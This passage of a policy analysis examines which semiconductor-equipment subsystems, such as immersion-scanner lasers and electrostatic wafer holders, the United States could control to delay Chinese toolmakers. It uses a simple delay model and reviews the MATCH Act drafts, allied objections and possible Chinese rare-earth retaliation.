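Suppose, using two invented figures, that 10,000 generators a year go to China as separate units and officials lose track of 2% of them. Toolmakers could then obtain 200, enough for several dozen machines. Either a fab or a solar-cell factory could pass on spare generators, and an inspector who visited a year later would find it hard to prove that the missing ones hadn't broken.

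A broad control would also cost suppliers more. An American generator maker would lose Chinese solar, display and medical customers as well as toolmakers, even though those sales contribute little to making advanced chips. China makes most of the world's solar cells, so the lost sales could be large. Chinese generator makers would win many of these customers and could use the income to develop more advanced products, as Hengyunchang did. A control on ordinary generators might then help China replace advanced ones.

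An end-use control avoids some of this cost because it covers only sales to toolmakers. But it depends on what the seller knows about the buyer, and the seller often knows little when the product is cheap and sold through a distributor.

For finished tools, Patel and colleagues would let Western companies compete to sell those that China finds easy to make, because Chinese companies will win that market anyway, and would join allies in restricting the harder ones. The same approach applied to subsystems would exempt ordinary pumps and generators. But Patel and colleagues also describe a risk of continued sales. Chinese fabs often run the same experiments on domestic and foreign tools side by side so that the domestic toolmaker can learn from the results. A toolmaker could compare a foreign generator with a domestic one in the same way.

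### A narrow technical threshold

The government could control only the versions that advanced chipmaking needs. For example, a rule could cover RF generators that can both retune within 10 milliseconds and pulse more than 10,000 times a second. Judging by Hengyunchang's specifications, this rule would cover generators for 7–14 nm chips but not those for 28 nm. Most generators for solar cells would probably be exempt too, though the government would have to check this against the foreign suppliers' catalogues.

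This threshold has three weaknesses. Hengyunchang already makes generators of this class in volume, so the control would leave China with fewer generators and less choice but wouldn't cut off its supply. A foreign supplier could also design a generator that retunes in 11 milliseconds, as Nvidia designed chips just below the limits, and the toolmaker might hardly notice the difference. Finally, some of a generator's features depend on software, so a supplier could sell a slower version that the buyer later unlocks, unless the rule covers what the hardware can do at any setting.

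A narrower rule could cover only power supplies that apply shaped voltages to the wafer. Hengyunchang was still validating its first product with complex waveforms at the end of 2025, and solar factories have little need for such supplies. This rule would cost suppliers less and be easier to enforce, but Chinese toolmakers could still import everything they need for somewhat older machines.

Wafer size is a simpler criterion. McGuire proposed controlling all tools that can process 300 mm wafers, because all advanced chips are made on wafers of that size. The same criterion would work for wafer holders and robots, which have to fit the wafer. Customs officers could check it with a tape measure, and it would exempt most equipment for solar cells. But it would also cover parts for tools that make many older chips, since most fabs that can make 90 nm chips or better use 300 mm wafers. It wouldn't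 work for pumps and generators, which don't have to match the size of the wafer.

### The subsystems compared

The table rates foreign availability for a control that the United States imposes alone, so a high rating counts against the control. The ratings are judgements based on the evidence above.

| Subsystem | Foreign availability | Main suppliers outside the United States | Difficulty for Chinese firms | Strength of evidence |
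|---|---|---|---|---|
| RF generators, ordinary | High | Germany, Japan | Moderate, already in volume production | Fairly good |
| RF generators and matching networks for advanced etching | Fairly high | Germany, Japan, Switzerland | High | Moderate |
| Dry pumps | Very high | Britain, Japan | Moderate | Fairly good |
| Turbomolecular pumps | High | Britain, Japan, Germany | Fairly high | Weak |
| Isolation valves | High | Switzerland | Fairly low | Weak: one source, from 2024 |
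| Transfer valves for advanced processes | Very high | Switzerland | High | Weak: one source, from 2024 |
| Mass flow controllers for advanced processes | High | Japan | High | Weak: mostly from 2024 and 2025 |
| Gas lines and cabinets | High | Several countries | Low | Fairly good |
| Electrostatic wafer holders for advanced processes | High | Japan | Very high | Weak: no market data |
| Vacuum robots | High | Japan | Fairly high | Weak: sources differ |
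| Electron-beam columns | Low, because makers rarely sell them separately | Japan | Very high | Weak: indirect |
| Light sources and detectors for inspection | High for detectors, unclear for light sources | Japan | Probably high | Very weak |

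## Third test: estimating the delay and ranking the candidates

A control delays a Chinese toolmaker only if the toolmaker's stock of the subsystem runs out before a replacement arrives, and only if nothing else would have delayed the machine for as long. On the public evidence, the subsystems most likely to meet both conditions are lasers for immersion scanners and electrostatic wafer holders for advanced etching tools. Both controls would need Japan's cooperation. There is no comparably strong candidate in public sources for a control that the United States imposes alone.

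### A simple model of the delay

The model below is this reference's own simplification and doesn't come from any published source. It needs three estimates for each subsystem, all in years from the day the control takes effect:

- **d (domestic):** how long before a Chinese version passes qualification and its maker can supply enough units.
- **f (foreign):** how long before suppliers outside the control can fill the gap.
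- **s (stock):** how long the toolmaker's stock will last at its planned rate of production.

The toolmaker will use whichever replacement arrives first. The gap, or time without supply, is therefore:

**gap = max(0, min(d, f) − s)**

If the control covers every foreign supplier, the gap depends only on d and s. The trade-press article *USA Stops Delivery of Chip Manufacturing Equipment to Hua Hong* (All About Industries) applies similar reasoning to the complete tools in the 2026 order against Hua Hong.

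Counting only the time to a first working product can underestimate d. In 2011 China's science ministry began a project to replace the imported steel balls in ballpoint pens. The state-owned steelmaker TISCO succeeded after five years and 60 million yuan of public money. But according to the newsletter The Asymmetric, China still imports 80% of its pen balls, partly because TISCO's didn't work well with pen makers' Swiss machines or their Japanese and German ink. Pen makers could keep importing, so they had little reason to adapt. A toolmaker under a control would try harder, but it would still have to fit a new part into a machine designed around a foreign one.

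For a subsystem that already has a working Chinese prototype, a reasonable first guess for d is two to six years. The low figure is based on Hengyunchang's RF supplies and the high figure on Hanbell's pumps.

Stock is harder to estimate because companies rarely disclose it. It can be large. CSIS reports that Huawei built up several years' supply of American chips before the US closed gaps in its controls. Purchase records may also understate stock, because companies can take parts from machines they already have. A chip industry executive quoted in KrASIA's *China snaps up US chip tools via Southeast Asia* said Chinese chipmakers were doing this with consumable parts to repair other machines.

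The formula applies to a machine already in production. If the rest of a new machine won't be ready until year T, the toolmaker uses almost none of its stock before then, and the gap shrinks to max(0, min(d, f) − T − s). A control on a scanner's light source therefore causes no delay if the optics take longer to develop than the replacement source.

### Three invented subsystems

In this example, A and B have no foreign supplier outside the control. C has one that could replace the American supplier within six months, unless the foreign supplier's government joins the control.

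| Subsystem | d | f | s | Gap if the United States acts alone | Gap if allies join |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5 | None | 1 | 4 | 4 |
| B | 2 | None | 1.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| C | 6 | 0.5 | 1 | 0 | 5 |

C is the hardest of the three for Chinese firms to make, but a control by the US alone causes no delay, because non-US units arrive while the toolmaker still has six months of stock. If allies join the control, the toolmaker has to wait for the Chinese version, and the delay is longest for C.

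Suppose that all three go into the same etching tool and that separate teams work on the replacements at the same time. The toolmaker can't deliver a machine with any of the three missing, but it can wait for all the replacements at once, so the production it loses equals the longest gap, not the sum of the gaps. If the United States alone controls all three, the toolmaker loses four years of production, not four and a half. If allies join, it loses five years, not nine and a half. This holds even if the shortages begin at different times, because the toolmaker doesn't use up its other stocks while production is stopped.

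If allies cooperate, a government that already controls A therefore gains only one more year of delay by controlling C, and none by controlling B. An extra control adds delay only if its gap is the longest, if the estimates are uncertain, or if the same scarce engineers have to solve both problems.

Uncertainty can make a second control worthwhile as insurance. Suppose two subsystems each have an even chance of a two-year or a six-year gap. Controlling one causes an average delay of four years. If the government controls both, the delay is six years unless both gaps are short, which has a one-in-four chance, so the average rises to five years. This assumes that the outcomes are independent. If both depend on the same breakthrough, the second control adds less. *Impact of capacity volatility and input substitutability on supply chain resilience* (2026) also found, in a more abstract simulation,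 that supply networks with more single-supplier layers could meet less demand.

Shared engineers have a larger effect in the example. If one team has to replace A and then B, it finishes A in year five and B in year seven. B's gap grows from six months to five and a half years and becomes the longest. Khan made a similar argument about whole tools in 2021, saying that China could concentrate billions of dollars of subsidies on lithography if allies controlled only that, whereas replacing every controlled tool at once would be "daunting". For subsystems, the effect is probably real but smaller than in the example, because ceramics specialists can't do much for a laser project, nor laser specialists for a ceramics project. The projects would mostly compete for the toolmaker's own test engineers and for time on fabs' production lines.

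### Which rankings survive

The next table changes the estimates and recalculates the gaps.

| Change | A | B | C, US alone | C, with allies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4 | 0.5 | 0 | 5 |
| Chinese versions take half as long | 1.5 | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| Chinese versions take 50% longer | 6.5 | 1.5 | 0 | 8 |
| Stocks are twice as large | 3 | 0 | 0 | 4 |
| There are no stocks | 5 | 2 | 0.5 | 6 |
| C's foreign supplier needs two years | 4 | 0.5 | 1 | 5 |
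| A foreign supplier that analysts overlooked can replace A within a year | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | 5 |

A stays ahead of B in every row except the last, where one overlooked supplier removes A's entire gap. An analyst with limited time should therefore look for other suppliers before estimating whether a Chinese version will take five years or six.

Most of these changes affect every subsystem in the same direction, but real errors may not. Suppose a Chinese version of A could take three, five or seven years, B one, two or four, and C four, six or nine, with each figure equally likely. A then has a longer gap than B in eight of the nine possible combinations, so choosing A over B is fairly safe. With allies, C has a longer gap than A in only six of nine, so the choice between A and C could easily be wrong.

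### Prototypes and volume production

A toolmaker needs far fewer subsystems to develop a machine than to sell it in quantity. If it has 400 units of A, enough for a year of planned production, and its engineers use ten a year for development, it can set aside 50 to keep development going for the five years until the Chinese version is ready. Production would then stop about six weeks earlier than it otherwise would. The control would stop production for about four years without interrupting development.

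A stockpile protects development less when the next model needs a better version of the subsystem than the one in stock. Machines developed with stockpiled foreign parts may also have to be retested when the toolmaker switches to Chinese parts, which could take another year if fabs treat the new part as they treat a new pump. A control on volume production can also slow development indirectly, because a toolmaker that isn't delivering machines gets little feedback from fabs.

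The difference matters less for lasers, because Aishengna needs so few that it could stockpile for production almost as easily as for development.

### When a control speeds up Chinese suppliers

Chinese companies prefer to buy important components from trusted foreign suppliers rather than untested domestic ones, according to CSET's *Summary of Chokepoints*, which covers a 2018 series in a Chinese state newspaper. A control gives the domestic suppliers customers, so d may be shorter with the control than without it.

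Suppose Chinese firms would take eight years to qualify A if imports continued, but only five under a control. The gap should be calculated from the five years, which makes it four years. An analyst who extrapolates from past progress would use the eight years and predict a gap of seven. Washington would gain four years of delay, but the control would also end China's dependence on the imported part three years early, so Washington couldn't use the same control again in years six to eight.

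Now suppose B would take six years with imports and two under a control. The toolmaker then loses six months of production under the control but ends its dependence four years earlier. If its stock lasts two years instead of one and a half, the control causes no delay and still ends the dependence early, so from Washington's point of view it is worse than no control.

Charles Wessner, who studies innovation policy, warned Congress in general terms about this effect. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) describes a game-theoretic model in which very strict controls can backfire by speeding up a rival's innovation, while very lenient ones allow persistent evasion. Neither gives a figure for how much shorter d becomes, which is necessary for an estimate for a particular subsystem.

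Waiting doesn't fully preserve China's dependence either. Chinese companies already expect controls on subsystems, so some of the reduction in d has probably happened. The model also leaves out differences in reliability. A Chinese part that barely passes qualification may be less reliable than the import it replaces, so the toolmaker's machines could stay worse after the gap closes.

### Published ways of choosing what to control

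Several researchers have tried to identify chokepoints by measuring market concentration. Akimitsu (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*, used the Herfindahl-Hirschman Index (HHI), which is the sum of the squares of suppliers' percentage market shares. A market with one supplier scores 10,000, and US competition authorities treat a market above 1,800 as highly concentrated. EUV scanners score 10,000, high-bandwidth memory 4,174 and chip-design software 2,030.

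The index is a poor guide to whether a control will work. The invented RF generator market in the first test would score 4,600, but a US control in that example caused no lasting shortage. The leading supplier's nationality also matters. Emerging Technology Observatory's *Beyond TSMC and EUV* lists tools that bond and align wafers as a chokepoint because one Austrian company, EV Group, has 83% of the market. The United States can't count on controlling those tools without Austria's help.

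Akimitsu also explains why delay is a better measure of harm than price. A higher price for an input hardly matters if the input is a small share of a product's cost, but the product still can't be made without that input. An etching tool that sells for $5 million might contain ten RF generators costing about $11,000 each, or roughly 2% of its price. Paying smugglers double would add only about $110,000 to the cost of making the tool, so a control has to make the generators unavailable, not just more expensive.

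Other researchers start from the technologies China says it lacks. The state newspaper *Science and Technology Daily* described 35 of them in a 2018 series. CSET notes that the articles discuss the short- and long-term effects of losing named foreign suppliers, which is close to what an estimate of delay requires. But the series is eight years old, and writers who want funding for a technology have a reason to exaggerate China's dependence on it.

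Chinese researchers have designed a method for choosing which of China's own technologies to restrict. They used patent data and expert reviews to assess each technology's necessity, feasibility and impact, and listed 63, according to The Star's *China team drafts ‘comprehensive’ sanctions list targeting US, allies* (2026). Feasibility includes whether foreign alternatives exist, so it overlaps with the first test here. The lead author says that the work is academic and that the government hasn't adopted it.

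Lee and Kleinhans rated each stage of chip production on nine criteria, including barriers to entry and potential as a chokepoint, and displayed the results as a heat map. They also judged how likely China was to catch up within five to ten years. They let readers decide which criteria mattered most. This approach shows the trade-offs clearly but doesn't produce a ranking.

Khan's decision tree is more useful for choosing controls. He would control an item only if every producing country takes part and China can't make it, and he lists the smallest viable group of countries for each item. He judged that controls on equipment for 45 nm and below would have only a moderate effect because China already had many fabs in that range. Controls at 16 nm and below would work for longer, while a limit of 5 nm might last longest but restrict too little to matter much. His method comes closest to the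 three tests, but he applied it mainly to whole tools and materials, and his analysis reflects the situation in 2021.

The US lawmakers' February 2026 letter, quoted in India Weekly, in effect applies only the second test. It relies on allies to address foreign availability, and the controls it proposes would cover parts that China can't make today but could make within a year.

Published estimates of delay are mostly for EUV scanners. IAPS expects that China will have to match the 17 years and €6 billion that ASML spent on research. McGuire cites a forecast by ASML's chief executive that China will need 10 to 15 years to match the company's best machines. Neither figure can serve as d for a laser or a mirror, since each covers all the other parts of the scanner as well. In 2021, CSET urged the US government to prioritize assessing which components were chokepoints, but the published methods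 still contain little about components.

### Why adding up scores misleads

A common alternative, adding up each candidate's scores on every test, can rank the candidates in the wrong order. Suppose B and C each get 0 to 10 points for lack of foreign availability, difficulty of domestic production and small stocks. If the United States acts alone, C might score 0, 10 and 8, for a total of 18, and B might score 10, 3 and 2, for a total of 15. C ranks above B, although a control on B causes a delay of six months. A control on C causes none, because a foreign supplier is ready to deliver it, however hard it is to make in China.

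Multiplying the scores solves this only if the scale includes zero. On a scale of 1 to 10, a candidate that fails one test but gets 10 on the other two has a total score of 100 (1 × 10 × 10), while one that gets 4 on every test has a total of 64.

*A Systematic Approach to Constructing a Chance-and-Risk Matrix for Semiconductor Supply Chains* (Salkić, Fichtl and colleagues, 2026) uses both averaging and multiplication to rank risks that chip companies and their suppliers disclose. One step averages an event's magnitude, likelihood, relevance and duration, so an event with a likelihood of zero can still score 0.75 out of 1. That may be harmless when helping analysts sort thousands of risks, which is the paper's purpose. But its rankings agreed only moderately with experts' (a correlation of 0.55), even after an AI model adjusted the scores. It is safer to drop any subsystem that fails a test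 outright, then rank the rest by their estimated gaps.

### The candidates

In the ranking below, a strong candidate would probably cause a delay of years if the United States and one other government acted together. A conditional candidate might do so, but only if more governments joined or an important uncertainty was resolved in its favour. A weak candidate would probably cause little delay. The ranks are judgements, because nobody has published values for d, f and s for these subsystems.

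| Subsystem | Rank | Partners the United States would need | Main reason | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lasers for immersion scanners | Strong | Japan | The known Chinese prototype is for much older scanners | Moderate |
| Electrostatic wafer holders for advanced etching | Strong | Japan | Very hard to make, and difficult to stockpile for future models | Low |
| Shaped-voltage power supplies for advanced etching | Conditional | Germany, Japan | A Chinese product is already in validation, so the gap may be short | Moderate |
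| Advanced mass flow controllers | Conditional | Japan | Scarce in China, but a control could change that quickly | Low |
| Advanced transfer valves | Conditional | Switzerland, perhaps others | Scarce in China in 2024, with little evidence since | Low |
| Turbomolecular pumps | Conditional | Britain, Japan, Germany | Needs three allies | Low |
| Advanced vacuum robots | Conditional | Japan | Sources disagree about Chinese versions | Low |
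| Lenses for immersion scanners | Conditional | Germany, Japan | Requires stopping the trade in used lenses | Low |
| EUV mirrors and drive lasers | Conditional | Germany | Any delay would come years from now | Low |
| Position sensors for stages | Conditional | Germany | Lack of know-how is probably the larger obstacle | Low |
| Light sources and detectors for inspection | Conditional | Japan | Little evidence about Chinese versions | Very low |
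| RF generators for 7 nm and above, dry pumps, isolation valves, gas lines | Weak | Several | Chinese firms already sell them | Fairly high |
| Complete wafer stages, electron-beam columns and EUV light sources | Weak | Not applicable | Chinese toolmakers can't normally buy them now | Moderate |

**Lasers for immersion scanners.** This estimate assumes that a Chinese laser good enough for these machines is four to eight years away, and that toolmakers have or can obtain one to three years' stock. If Japan joined the controls, toolmakers would then be without suitable lasers for one to seven years. If it didn't, Gigaphoton could probably start supplying them before the stock ran out. Both assumptions are rough guesses, and the estimate would change a great deal if the unnamed Japanese parts in Aishengna's scanners turned out not to be lasers.

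The delay also depends on which capability matters. An export control on lasers could hold up the 20 scanners that Aishengna plans to build in 2027. It might not directly delay a commercially viable 7 nm scanner, which the AI Futures Project expects in about 2035, because a Chinese laser could be ready by then. But if Aishengna built fewer machines in the meantime, it would learn less about overlay and reliability, which could delay the 7 nm scanner too.

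**Electrostatic wafer holders** do better than lasers on the third test because toolmakers need far more of them and stockpiled holders may not fit the next model. But the evidence is weak. If a Chinese toolmaker has quietly developed a good holder, the gap could be close to zero. If the gap is as long as it looks, adding controls on the generators and valves in the same etching tool would probably not lengthen the delay much.

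**Conditional candidates.** Mass flow controllers are the clearest case where a control might shorten d, because they are so cheap that toolmakers have had little reason to try Chinese ones.

If the mirrors are the part of an EUV machine that takes longest to replace, as the Shenzhen prototype suggests, a control on drive lasers would only be insurance against that estimate being wrong. Other EUV parts may still be left to control. Ball (2025), who helped draft the AI Action Plan, told Congress in *Export Control Loopholes* that American and allied companies may still sell China some subcomponents of EUV machines, but didn't name them.

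Controls imposed by the United States alone are generally weak, though the unnamed American subsystems in McGuire's testimony could be an exception. For the subsystems in the table, US-only controls would mostly lead to the same result that Ball calls "the worst of both worlds" in finished tools, where American companies lose the sales and China still gets the equipment.

The ranking also depends on what the controls are supposed to delay. A production line with only Chinese tools can't be more advanced than its scanner, so if the aim is to prevent such a line, delaying etching tools adds nothing until Chinese scanners catch up. But most Chinese fabs already have foreign scanners, and the advanced fabs can't buy new American etching tools. A shortage of wafer holders could limit production at those fabs much sooner than a shortage of lasers.

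## Writing the rule, bringing in allies and checking that it works

Once a government has chosen a subsystem to control, it must decide which sellers the rule will bind. Three of the four main legal forms the rule could take would leave a Japanese company free to supply Chinese toolmakers. The fourth, a wider foreign direct product rule, could stop that company but would antagonise the governments whose help the United States needs. Congress may soon settle part of this through the MATCH Act, which is reportedly included in a defence bill released on 8 December 2026. The act's April drafts gave allies 150 days to match US controls before the United States extended its own rules to their companies.

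### Four ways to write the rule

| Form | What it catches | What it misses | What the seller must know | How it tends to fail |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Country-wide listing by technical specification | Every sale to China of a part above the threshold, whoever the buyer is | Parts just below the threshold, and most allied parts unless allies adopt the same listing | The part's specifications and destination | Suppliers design parts to fall just below the limit, or Chinese products overtake it |
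| End-use control on toolmaking | Parts that the seller knows will go into a Chinese tool, even if their specifications are ordinary | Sales through distributors, and spares that fabs pass on | What the buyer will do with the part | Sellers don't know, or don't ask |
| Listing every Chinese toolmaker | Almost anything subject to US law that goes to a named company | Companies that are new, secret or renamed, and most allied parts | Who the buyer is, and who owns it if BIS revives its rule on affiliates | New companies appear faster than BIS can list them |
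| Foreign direct product rule extended to allied parts | Parts from Japan, Germany and elsewhere that contain a chip made with American technology | Parts without one of the product codes in the rule | The part's code and its final buyer | Allied governments refuse to help enforce it |

A country-wide listing is the easiest type of control to follow, because a seller can apply it with a data sheet and a delivery address. McGuire prefers this type for finished tools because it leaves less room for diversion inside China. It would also suit electrostatic wafer holders, which have few buyers outside the chip industry.

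It suits lasers less well, because Chinese fabs need spares for the scanners they already have. A listing that covers spares restricts fabs as well as toolmakers, but if BIS exempts them, some will end up in new Chinese scanners. BIS could reduce this diversion by letting suppliers ship a replacement only when the fab returns the worn-out unit, but someone would have to check the returns.

An end-use control depends on what the seller knows about the buyer. BIS could extend its existing control to ordinary EAR99 parts, but a company selling through a distributor in Shenzhen would still have little commercial reason to find out who the final buyers are.

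Listing toolmakers by name has the opposite problem. The seller's duty is clear, but BIS has to know that the toolmaker exists, which is hard with a company as secretive as Aishengna was. McGuire also cites GTX Semiconductor, which he says was set up explicitly to get around the restrictions on its listed parent.

### The "footnote 5" proposal

McGuire wants BIS to apply the Footnote 5 rule to all Chinese toolmakers. The rule now covers foreign-made items only in deals that involve certain listed companies, mostly advanced fabs. He would also suspend the exemption for 33 allied countries and restore it for each country that adopts equivalent controls. He expects this to stop Chinese toolmakers from receiving allied components and to put American component makers on an equal footing with their competitors.

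The proposal would achieve less than that unless BIS also changed which products the rule covers. Because the rule applies only to items with 3B codes, it would still not cover a Japanese RF generator developed for general use. To cover the generator, BIS would have to give it a 3B code or drop the code requirement for toolmakers. Dropping the requirement would extend the rule to almost everything that contains a chip, including products with no particular connection to chipmaking.

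McGuire's model is the coalition against Russia in 2022, when the United States applied its rules widely and exempted countries that imposed similar ones. But those countries already wanted to punish Russia. The Dutch government doesn't share Washington's view of how far to restrict sales to China, so an exemption may be a weaker incentive this time.

As evidence that extraterritorial rules work, McGuire points out that American toolmakers slowed their sales to restricted Chinese fabs in the three months after the December 2024 rule. This suggests that the rule closed a route through the companies' foreign subsidiaries. But we can infer little from it about whether a Japanese or German company would obey a US rule that its own government opposed.

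### What the MATCH Act says about components

In April 2026, members of Congress introduced the *Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware Act* (2026) in the U.S. House of Representatives and the *Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware (MATCH) Act* (2026) in the U.S. Senate. Both versions cover chipmaking equipment "or a component therefor", so they could apply to any of the subsystems discussed here.

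In both versions, US agencies must list the equipment and components that China and a few other "countries of concern" can't yet make in sufficient quantity and to the standard of the world's leading supplier. The Senate bill defines sufficient quantity as enough to meet 75% of demand in the countries of concern. It defines sufficient quality as good enough that advanced chipmakers elsewhere would be as willing to use the Chinese product as the market leader's, considering cost, throughput, reliability and precision.

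Few subsystems would fall outside that definition. Even ordinary RF generators would probably qualify, although controlling them would cause little delay. The definition amounts to a strict version of the second test. The bills rely on diplomacy to address foreign availability and don't require an estimate of delay.

The original House bill also treats the premises of every Chinese toolmaker, its subsidiaries and its joint-venture partners as "covered facilities". BIS wouldn't need to name each company, but sellers would have to work out whether an unfamiliar firm in Shanghai was developing chipmaking tools. Washington could bar almost any item from these facilities, including foreign products that merely contain a chip made with American technology. Unlike McGuire's proposal, this would stop the Japanese generator whatever its code.

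The timetable starts on the day the bill becomes law:

- By day 60, US agencies list the covered equipment, components and facilities.
- By day 90, they brief Congress on their talks with allies.
- By day 150, they report which allies have adopted matching controls, and the United States moves to impose its own controls on exports from the rest.
- The agencies can extend the deadline once, by up to 90 days, if an ally is taking concrete steps to comply.

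The relevant allies are all the countries that make covered equipment or components. They would probably include Japan and the Netherlands, as well as Switzerland for valves, Germany for optics and Britain for pumps.

The bills allow the United States to enforce the controls indirectly, by restricting what foreign toolmakers do with essential American components. It could, for instance, bar ASML from putting light sources from its Cymer business in San Diego into scanners for China. It would then be using subsystems to pressure an allied toolmaker rather than to delay a Chinese one.

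### How the drafts changed

Freifeld reported on 16 April that the House version had alarmed the industry and that the bill's sponsor, Michael Baumgartner, had prepared a narrower substitute within two weeks. The House Foreign Affairs Committee advanced the bill on 22 April.

| | House bill, 2 April | Senate bill, 13 April | House substitute, mid-April |
|---|---|---|---|
| Immersion DUV machines | Country-wide control | Country-wide control | Country-wide control |
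| Cryogenic etching tools, which cut deep holes at very low temperatures | Country-wide control | Country-wide control | No new country-wide control |
| Servicing at covered facilities | Licence, with a policy of refusal | Licence, with a policy of refusal | Licence, without a policy of refusal |
| Chinese toolmakers | Covered | Covered | Apparently not covered |
| Expiry | After five years | None | Not reported |

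Tom's Hardware's *US lawmakers amend new restrictions on Chinese chipmakers* calls the change on etching tools somewhat cosmetic, because existing controls already kept those tools from Chinese chipmakers. The change on toolmakers would matter far more for subsystems. Freifeld names only three Chinese companies that the substitute would cut off from foreign tools, the chipmakers SMIC, YMTC and CXMT. ChinaTalk's *Will the MATCH Act Change Chip Controls?*, written after the committee vote, names the same three and adds any Chinese facility that makes advanced chips, but neither source mentions toolmakers. If the substitute did drop toolmakers, a Japanese company could keep selling ordinary generators to Naura.

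### Where the bill stands

In early December it looked as if the Act might be delayed until 2027. Senator Ruben Gallego said it was too broad and needed amending before it could go into the annual defence bill, according to IO+'s *U.S. law affecting ASML may be postponed until 2027* (2026), published on the morning of 8 December.

That evening, negotiators released the text of the U.S. House of Representatives' *Michael D. Rogers National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026). It contains the MATCH Act and two bills on AI chips, according to Techkoll's *Förslag till amerikansk försvarslag innehåller tre lagar om chipexport till Kina* (2026), a Swedish summary of reports by the *South China Morning Post*, Bloomberg and others. Tim Scott, the chairman of the Senate Banking Committee, had agreed to include all three. The House Rules Committee was due to consider the text on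 9 December, before final votes in both chambers. Bloomberg expected Congress to pass new export controls within days.

The Act was therefore not yet law on 9 December, and its final wording may differ from the April drafts. Techkoll reports that the text presses allies to stop servicing tools at Chinese fabs. The most important detail for subsystems is whether the text still covers Chinese toolmakers. If it doesn't, the Act would mainly restrict finished machines, servicing and supplies to advanced fabs.

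### Servicing and spare parts

The April bills define servicing broadly, to include repairs, calibration, remote diagnosis, software updates, training and maintenance advice. American companies already can't do this work at advanced Chinese fabs, but ASML and Tokyo Electron can.

ChinaTalk reports that ASML and Tokyo Electron keep full-time staff at fabs to maintain and adjust their machines, and that some experts think the machines would stop working within a year without this staff. McGuire also doubts that China could keep its DUV machines running without ASML. But most of these engineers are Chinese, hired locally by the toolmakers or their subcontractors. If the two companies left, fabs could hire the same people, probably at higher pay.

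Fabs would find parts harder to replace than engineers, because lasers wear out, seals fail and gases run low however skilled the staff. According to ChinaTalk, it is unclear whether Cymer and Gigaphoton could still deliver lasers to a fab that ASML's engineers could no longer visit. The original House bill is clearer on this point because it would have barred nearly everything with a chip in it from covered facilities. A servicing ban that let spare parts through would probably hurt fabs for months rather than years.

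A servicing ban would also change the effect of a subsystem control. ChinaTalk warns that if foreign etching and deposition tools in Chinese fabs began to fail, the fabs would order more machines from Naura and AMEC. With free access to foreign parts, these toolmakers could fill the orders and gain experience from them. A subsystem control would make the orders harder to fill, because the toolmakers would be running short of parts when demand rose.

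### What the allies say

The Dutch government objects mainly to Washington deciding what Dutch companies may export. According to IO+, trade minister Sjoerdsma and prime minister Rob Jetten promised to do "everything in their power" to have the proposal scrapped, and Sjoerdsma planned talks in Washington on 9 and 10 December. Money is also at stake, since Chinese customers provide about a fifth of ASML's revenue. EconoTimes' *Dutch Government Pushes Back on Proposed U.S. Limits on China’s Access* (2026) reported in late November that the bill still targeted both immersion machines and support for equipment already in China.

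The European Commission has a similar position. In the week before the defence bill came out, the EU's trade commissioner, Maroš Šefčovič, said that allies must agree on export restrictions through consultation and shouldn't impose them unilaterally. He objected to the method, so the Commission might still accept a negotiated control.

Japan's position matters most for the two strongest candidates, lasers and wafer holders, but its government doesn't appear to have stated one publicly. The bill could affect Canon, Nikon and Tokyo Electron. Japan's interests probably depend on the product. Nikon would lose sales of whole machines under a ban on immersion scanners. A control on lasers for Chinese scanner makers would hold back a future competitor of Nikon's, and Gigaphoton would lose sales of perhaps 25 lasers by the end of 2027, judging by Aishengna's plans. The Japanese government might therefore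 accept the control on lasers more readily, although that control would achieve little without the ban on scanners.

ChinaTalk describes a precedent for Washington imposing controls without its allies' agreement. In 1982 the Reagan administration ordered American companies and their European subsidiaries to stop work on a Soviet gas pipeline to Western Europe. European governments told the companies to keep working, and the administration withdrew the sanctions a few months later.

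ChinaTalk argues that the MATCH Act would cause less of a rupture because Washington has been negotiating with the Dutch and Japanese for years, both governments already tolerate US rules that stop smuggling through other countries, and chipmaking tools matter less to their security than gas did to Europe's. These points are fair for finished tools, which the talks have covered so far, but less reassuring for subsystems. A broad control on components would also affect companies such as VAT in Switzerland and Edwards in Britain, whose governments have had a smaller part in the dispute.

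The Senate bill calls a diplomatic agreement, helped by "positive incentives", the most sustainable way to align controls. But it only requires officials to describe and assess incentives, and doesn't provide any. *Creating Effective Export Controls on Semiconductor Manufacturing Equipment* (Chen and Tozzi, 2026) also argues that the United States must rally its partners for the controls to work.

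### Chinese retaliation

Beijing opposes the bill as both an attack on China and pressure on third countries. When the House drafts appeared in April, Liu Pengyu, an embassy spokesman, accused Washington of trying to "coerce other countries into joining its technological blockade against China". In July, when Congress moved to add the three bills to the defence bill, Beijing called them a threat to global supply chains (Chow, 2026, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*).

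China's strongest retaliation would be to restrict exports of rare earths, metals that chipmaking tools use in small but essential amounts. China refines most of the world's supply. Magnets containing neodymium and dysprosium drive scanner stages and wafer-handling robots, and coatings of yttrium oxide protect etching chambers from the plasma. The companies that make the controlled subsystems would therefore be among the first to suffer, and many of them are in Japan and Germany. Joining a control is therefore more expensive for allies, even if they agree with its purpose.

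The threat has already affected US rules. In October 2025, less than two weeks after BIS extended its restrictions to the affiliates of listed companies, China announced new licence requirements for rare earths, with case-by-case review for uses in advanced chips and the machines that make them. In the truce that followed, China suspended those requirements for a year and BIS suspended the affiliates rule, which would have reached toolmakers' subsidiaries and is still on hold.

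ChinaTalk suggests that Beijing might retaliate less if Congress imposed the controls than if the president did, because he could say that the law left him no choice. It compares the Act to the Jackson–Vanik amendment of 1974, which denied the Soviet Union normal trade terms but, in ChinaTalk's view, did little damage to the administration's relations with Moscow. It also admits that Beijing may not care who imposed the controls. The comparison with Jackson–Vanik seems optimistic, because the Soviet Union had no equivalent of rare earths to withhold.

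### Consultation or surprise

Allies want time to consult, but Chinese toolmakers can use the same time to stockpile. The simple model of delay shows when the time is worth giving. In the earlier example, subsystem A has no supplier outside the control, while subsystem C has one that can replace the American supplier in six months unless its government joins the control.

Suppose Washington gives eight months' notice, roughly the 240 days that the April bills allow with an extension. During that time toolmakers buy at twice their normal rate, which adds eight months' supply to their stock. Chinese suppliers also start urgent work eight months before the control takes effect.

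| | Gap after a surprise control by the United States alone | Gap after eight months' notice, if allies join | Gap after eight months' notice, if allies refuse |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4 years | 2.7 years | 2.7 years |
| C | 0 | 3.7 years | 0 |

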